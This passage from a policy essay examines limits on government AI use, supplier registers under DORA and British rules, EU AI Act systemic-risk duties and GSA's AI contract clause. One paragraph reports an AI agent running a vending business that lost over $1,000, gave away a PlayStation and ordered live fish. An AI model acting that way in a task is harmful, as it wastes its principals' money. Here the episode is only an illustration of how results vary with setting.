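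Almost any project could look negligible without a limit to compare it with. When the Bureau of Land Management leased land to two huge coal mines in Wyoming, it said that refusing would not change national emissions, because other mines would supply the same coal. In 2017 a federal appeals court found that assumption irrational, since removing so much coal from the market would have raised its price. The court ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but did not cancel the leases.

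In 2020 the first Trump administration deleted the requirement to consider cumulative effects, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the council repealed all its rules under the Act, effective in April. The council noted in its guidance that the Act never uses the term "cumulative effects". Agencies now follow their own procedures.

That May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved the line had written a study of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the board had not adequately examined the extra drilling at one end and refining at the other. All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that an agency need not study the effects of separate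 projects, and that judges should defer heavily to agencies on how far a study has to go. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three, agreed on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject the railway over what people would do with the oil.

The ruling is less of an obstacle to an AI checkpoint than it looks. The railway's opponents wanted the board to predict what other companies would do because of the line, whereas the benefits office would only add its own 0.3 GWh to a published total. OMB could require that by memo, without relying on environmental law. Sotomayor's reasoning still matters for the checkpoint's design, because an office that has no power to refuse or change a deployment has little reason to study its effect on the total. A checkpoint that exists only in a memo would also be even easier to repeal than the 1978 rules were.

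### What AI impact assessments leave out

Governments already require impact assessments for some AI systems, and these would be a convenient place to check new deployments against a budget. At present, the assessments cover one system at a time. Canada's federal government makes its departments fill in a questionnaire that gives each automated decision system an impact level from one to four. The level depends partly on effects on ecosystems, but only those of the system's decisions, such as where to allow fishing, and not those of the electricity it uses. The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, how often, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it, but they don't have to find out whether another agency is using the same model on the same people.

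These assessments are still useful because a tool could fit within all three budgets but discriminate against disabled claimants, which only a close look at the tool would reveal. The checkpoint would add entries for electricity, supplier and model to the form, and the owner would supply the totals to compare them with.

### Paying from a common fund

If the housing and disability programmes helped to pay for the food programme's new model, as suggested earlier, they might break federal law. Agencies can spend money only on the purposes Congress provided it for, and one agency generally can't add to another's budget. The Economy Act lets one agency order goods or services from another and pay for them. The housing programme could probably pay for a test of its own tool that way, but paying for the food programme's new model would be harder to justify.

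A jointly funded owner faces a more specific obstacle in Congress's annual spending laws, which have long barred agencies from pooling money to finance an interagency board or council unless a statute specifically allows it. An exception lets agencies send a capped amount to GSA for management projects that OMB approves. That might cover the shared test or the published totals, but probably not a permanent body with its own staff. New Zealand avoided the problem by giving the boards statutory authority to hold money.

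Agencies would struggle to build up the fund for leaving a supplier, because much of their money expires at the end of the fiscal year and can't be set aside for a failure that may never come. A 2017 law lets large agencies keep, for three years, money meant for improving their technology. It also created a central Technology Modernization Fund, but that fund's authority to make new awards lapsed in December 2025. An emergency fund with similar authority could lapse when an agency needed it.

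Congress could pay for the exit fund with a small levy. GSA already collects 0.75% of sales under its main purchasing schedules to cover its costs. The same rate on $1 billion of AI orders a year would raise $7.5 million, so it would take nearly seven years to accumulate $50 million. The levy would raise almost nothing on the products for which the fund is most needed, because 0.75% of a $0.47 deal is a third of a cent, so Congress would have to base the levy on use rather than sales.

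### Objections

Budgets can look more exact than they are. The 70 GWh figure would depend on energy estimates that suppliers have not confirmed and usage counts that agencies can't fully check. FedScoop cites Gartner's complaint that AI vendors are not open about how they calculate and bill tokens. If the true energy per task were 50% higher than the official factor, a government reporting 90 GWh would actually be using 135 GWh. The owner can publish a range beside each total and ignore small overruns, but it can't remove the uncertainty. Britain's departmental shares also show that an admittedly rough number is easy to drop. The other two budgets are more reliable because officials can count functions and decisions.

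Agencies would also game the limits. They could label a critical function as merely useful, or make a fallback test so easy that any fallback would pass. Britain's milestones show a milder form of this problem, in which departments are held accountable for publishing reports because reports are easy to finish. Random audits would help, as would rules that leave less to an agency's judgement. For example, OMB could write the list of critical functions itself.

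Agencies would most likely get around an electricity budget by moving AI use to contractors. Randerson (2008), in *Government lagging on CO2 curbs, say MPs*, reports that a parliamentary committee criticised Britain's defence ministry for trying to move some of its emissions "off balance sheet". An agency could do the same with AI by paying a consultancy to process claims, since GSA would never see the consultancy's token bill. Contracts could require firms to report the AI they use on government work above a certain size. But a consultancy with both government and private clients would have to divide its bill between them, and would have an incentive to assign as little as possible to the government.

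The most serious objection is that budgets could prevent useful work. The claims agent that reads two million files would use 0.3 GWh, about as much as 28 American homes use in a year. If it were rejected at the checkpoint because the reserve was empty, disabled people would wait longer for their money and the government would save very little electricity. That would be hard to defend. An electricity budget for government AI is therefore best run as a published total with a high price for overruns, at least until the government uses enough electricity to strain a grid.

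Firm limits are easier to justify for dependence and correlated errors. They seldom stop an agency from using AI, since it can usually choose another supplier or model, or keep its staff practised at doing the work themselves. Some offices will get their second-best tool, however. If that tool wrongly refused 6% of eligible claimants instead of 5%, a programme with 100,000 eligible claimants would turn away another 1,000 people but spare 4,700 others from losing all three benefits. That trade looks worthwhile. If the tool wrongly refused 10%, the programme would turn away 5,000 more people to spare about 4,500, so it should keep the shared model and pay for more human review.

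## Placing duties on the suppliers that agencies share

Budgets and checkpoints work only if thousands of offices report what they use. Because those offices buy from far fewer companies, a government could put duties on those companies instead.

### What a supplier can and cannot fix

Officials can visit a few dozen companies and question their engineers, which nobody could do for 3,611 separate uses. Suppliers also know more about the AI than their customers do. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of British financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built the model.

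A supplier's change also reaches every customer. Google's efficiency gains reduced its customers' electricity use per prompt without any effort from them, and no agency could have built the cache that saves most of the energy in a Copilot request. Calabresi's principle therefore implies that the supplier should often pay.

But suppliers don't choose what their customers do. An agency that moves its staff from short chats to agents will use far more electricity, even if its supplier makes each task somewhat more efficient. Results also vary with the setting, so a supplier that tests a system only in its own offices can miss failures that occur elsewhere. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its offices, where a second attempt with better models and oversight tools went much better than the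 first. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

Suppliers also pass on their costs, and fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If complying with a new law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of sales for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. A rule meant to make it safer to rely on two large companies could drive out their smaller rivals, unless it exempts companies below a certain size.

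Official recognition can make a supplier more important too. In 2012 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated eight clearing houses and payment systems whose failure could spread through the financial system. Regulators supervise them more closely, but the law also lets the Federal Reserve give them accounts and, in unusual circumstances, lend to them. That support is sensible for a payment system, but if AI suppliers were designated in a similar way, an agency choosing between two model companies might reasonably prefer the one the government could not allow to fail, which would add to the concentration.

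### How Europe turns contracts into a list

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating shared suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Each firm must keep a register of all its technology service contracts and report on it to its national supervisor every year.

For each contract, a firm enters the supplier's official identification code, the business function that uses the service and whether that function is critical. For a critical function, the firm also lists the subcontractors behind the supplier, rates how hard the supplier would be to replace and records whether it has an exit plan. The code lets a computer recognise the same company in two registers. In the US federal inventory, by contrast, an agency can type "AI Service Provider" as the name of its vendor. A list of subcontractors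 also reveals indirect dependence, such as ICE's use of NEC's software through another agency's contract.

The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets then combine the registers. They consider how much disruption a supplier's failure would cause, how important the firms that depend on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. They examine a supplier more closely only if it passes minimum thresholds, such as supporting critical functions at 10% of firms of one kind. DORA also requires the authorities to consider indirect reliance. A cloud company with direct contracts with 300 of 4,000 banks might look minor, but the registers could show that another 600 banks use software that runs on it.

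Each candidate gets six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 companies:

- Cloud: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle
- IT services: Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services
- Data centres and telecoms: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange
- Software and financial data: Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, and SAP

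The authorities managed this with imperfect records. In a 2024 trial, only 6.5% of nearly 1,000 registers passed all 116 data checks, though half of the rest failed fewer than five. The US government could likewise start a register of AI suppliers before every agency's entries are complete.

None of the 19 companies mainly makes AI models. But many firms use such models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so the list already covers part of their dependence on AI models. A bank that subscribes directly to a chatbot should record it in its register as a technology service, so a model company could appear on a later list.

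Each designated company has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an information request or an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with sales of €365 billion a year, the maximum would be €10 million a day.

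The penalties do not apply to a company that cooperates but rejects the overseer's recommendations. It has to explain its refusal, which the authorities can make public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with it. This threat is weakest against the suppliers DORA is meant for, which the authorities designated partly because their customers would struggle to leave.

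DORA also leaves every bank fully responsible for its own technology risks, so the supplier's duties add to the bank's. This answers the worry that customers will become less careful once someone oversees their supplier. But the overseers check security, continuity and recovery from outages, not mistakes that customers share. A model could therefore pass every inspection while ten banks used it to turn down the same creditworthy borrowers.

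### Britain's unused power

Britain gave the Treasury a similar power in 2023. After consulting the financial regulators, it can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules for designated companies took effect on 1 January 2025.

Two of these rules are worth copying for government AI. The first requires a designated supplier to have arrangements for ending its service in an orderly way, including moving the work to another company if necessary and returning the customer's data. This gives part of the work of leaving to the supplier, which knows its own system best. The second forbids a designated supplier from suggesting that regulators endorse it, which should limit the prestige it gains from designation.

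On 20 October 2025 an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted Lloyds Bank and the website of Britain's tax authority, among many others. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company, more than a year after the regulators finished their rules. The committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. The European authorities have to publish and update their list every year, whereas the Treasury could leave its power unused by doing nothing.

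Financial authorities have become more worried about AI suppliers in particular. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that relying on a small number of AI suppliers could be dangerous, especially if firms could not switch quickly. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, used generative AI suppliers as its case study of concentration. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the risks. The American council's 2025 annual report called for monitoring the widespread adoption of AI in finance for cyber and national security risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*.

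In the British survey, the three most frequently named suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The supply of models was therefore less concentrated than the supply of cloud services in 2024, which fits the European list, where cloud companies are prominent and model companies are absent.

### Whether "systemic risk" covers sheer numbers

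The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that make general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties apply earlier than those of the public bodies that use AI. Gardhouse and colleagues note that in June 2026 the EU delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those rules include the requirement that public bodies assess effects on people's rights.

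The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", a term that suggests the duties cover combined harms. Whether they do depends on two provisions that don't fit together very well. The first determines which models the duties apply to. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Its criteria include the number of users, and the Act presumes a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. Wide use can therefore bring a model under the extra duties.

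The other provision defines the systemic risks that the model's maker has to look for. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or the harm they could do. Taken literally, this means that reach makes a risk larger, but the risk itself has to come from the models' capabilities.

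Suppose 15,000 businesses and benefit offices use a modest model that took only 10²⁴ operations to train. The Commission could designate it because of its reach. Its maker would then have to look for risks specific to very advanced capabilities, which the model does not have. The risks from 15,000 customers depending on it, or from it making the same mistake in all their offices, would not clearly count.

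The EU's voluntary code of practice for model makers takes a similar approach. It singles out four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must also consider other risks, such as those to the environment, economic security and critical infrastructure. But the code treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential feature of a systemic risk, and growth with the model's reach as only a contributing one.

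Electricity use fails this test most clearly, because a small model that enough people use can strain a grid as badly as an advanced one. Dependence fails it too, since customers can come to depend on any popular software. Correlated errors are a closer case. A wrong refusal usually comes from something a model does badly, which is hard to describe as a high-impact capability, but a regulator could cite Kim and colleagues' results to argue that shared mistakes become a bigger problem as capabilities improve. Even then, each company would assess only its own model, and nobody would have a duty to compare the models.

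Lawmakers can base a supplier's duties on how many people use its service. The EU's Digital Services Act places special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, whatever technology they run on. These services have to assess systemic risks that come from how people use them as well as from their design. A similar rule for AI models would cover a widely used model even if its capabilities were unremarkable.

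Gardhouse and colleagues object more broadly that the AI Act assumes a model or system has clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly divided roles for its makers and users. They think rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when organisations put agents to work. Their main concern is a single agent whose maker, seller and user each have only part of the relevant information. The objection is stronger for thousands of unconnected deployments, whose combined effects no one company would document.

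### The American contract clause

As a customer, the US government can also put duties on its suppliers. If GSA writes good terms into its standard contracts, every agency that buys through them benefits, including those that would not have thought to ask for them.

AI contracts could be improved, at least at the state level. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports that about 77% of the provisions in state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah were boilerplate, and only 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. It also warns that when many governments buy under one jointly negotiated contract, they all get the same terms, including the bad ones.

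GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a full draft of an AI clause published in March, would have helped agencies switch suppliers. It would have required contractors to use open data formats and interfaces and to avoid proprietary technology that created dependence. They would also have had to provide tools for exporting all the government's data, including past conversations and uploaded documents, in a form that let another system rebuild it. Before replacing a model, they would have had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.

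The draft also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it. GSA could have built something like DORA's register from those disclosures, although the draft did not require anyone to collect them in one place.

Industry objected to other parts, particularly a ban on foreign AI components and a rule that the AI must not refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just fallen out over a similar demand. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule survived in the next draft, which GSA published in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it was gone, while Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions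 that stayed largely the same. This matters for shared suppliers because a company that isn't allowed to refuse a use has a good argument that it shouldn't be held responsible for it.

Letson and colleagues also report that the June draft kept the export requirements and added a rule that contractors give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model. The draft spread the duties across the whole supply chain, with separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers.

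That led to a dispute over who should be responsible for what. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the more than 75 comments that companies and trade groups filed. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models that it does not control. Nvidia objected instead that the terms would bind publishers of open models who might never receive any government data. Both objections are fair, and they show how easily a duty on "the supplier" can fall on a company that cannot meet it.

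GSA issued its clause at the end of September as a change to its own policy, effective 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the duties now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia had asked for obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

That rule makes sense for protecting data but works badly for correlated errors. If three agencies run the same open model on their own computers, they share its mistakes, even though the model's publisher never sees a claim. Data protection can also prevent a supplier from finding such errors. The June draft required "eyes off" systems that keep the contractor's staff from viewing government data, so staff at a company that complied could not check whether its model had refused the same applicant at three agencies.

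The final clause covers more of what agencies buy than the June version did. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause applies to chatbots and agents, and to document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. It therefore covers some of the AI in office software that the government's buying rules had missed. It does not apply to AI that contractors use only on their own internal systems, so it leaves the consultancy loophole open.

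The same alert describes a new category called "government usage context", which covers records that reveal the government's nonpublic workloads or methods. This might prevent a supplier from publishing how much each agency uses its models, in which case GSA would have to collect and publish those totals itself.

The clause probably helps agencies switch suppliers only a little. The main revisions that Will lists include no change to the export requirements, and GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison that would confirm they survived. If they did, they make it faster to replace a supplier, and a notice period gives an agency more time to do it. But exported files would have sped up only a small part of the Pentagon's exit from Claude, which took about seven times as long as a 30-day notice period.

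The clause gives agencies limited help with the cost of leaving a supplier. A contractor has to pay for shutting down its system only if the agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failings, and even then it pays no more than 25% of the order's value. If the supplier goes bankrupt or the agency wants to switch, the agency pays.

The government also gained the right to suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. This makes it easier to order a sudden exit like the one in February, and offices that depend on the suspended model might get no notice.

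Most reactions to the final version were about other things. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology calls that version a significant improvement, and several people welcome the removal of most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of the government market. If so, agencies would have fewer suppliers to switch to, even if their data were portable.

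### Treating AI as critical infrastructure

*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes going beyond contracts. The group wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy and water. The government would then name a lead agency for AI, define which companies belong to the sector, set up ways for them to share information about threats, and develop security standards. The group also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements, because designation alone mostly brings coordination.

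The proposal relies on a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. To be designated, a sector must provide common functions to the economy, government or society, and disrupting it must have debilitating effects on security, the economy or public health and safety. Existing rules must also fail to manage its risks, and designation must bring real benefits.

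AI passes the third part fairly easily, since no federal body is responsible for tracking how many agencies rely on one model. The second part is harder to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure measures use, but a clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot every day could still write them without it. The military evidence is stronger. The group cites the Pentagon's plan to build Maven, its intelligence analysis system, into command and control throughout the armed forces, and the use of AI for targeting in Iran.

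The proposal also defines the sector very broadly, to include model developers, data centres, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. A lead agency would do better to start with the services whose loss would quickly hurt people and work back to their suppliers, as in DORA's registers. Otherwise it could spend years coordinating with chip manufacturers without learning which benefit offices would stop working if one model failed.

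The group says that federal agencies lack a map of the sector's assets. Making one would probably be the most useful result of designation for agencies that share suppliers. The group is also right to worry that a weakness in one model can spread to the software that other companies build on it, and designation would help contain attacks that exploit this.

However, critical infrastructure policy aims to protect a sector and keep it running, and some combined harms come from AI that is running normally. Secure models can still lead every agency to reject the same applicants. For electricity, designating AI as critical infrastructure might make matters worse, because data centre operators could use the designation to argue for priority when a grid runs short.
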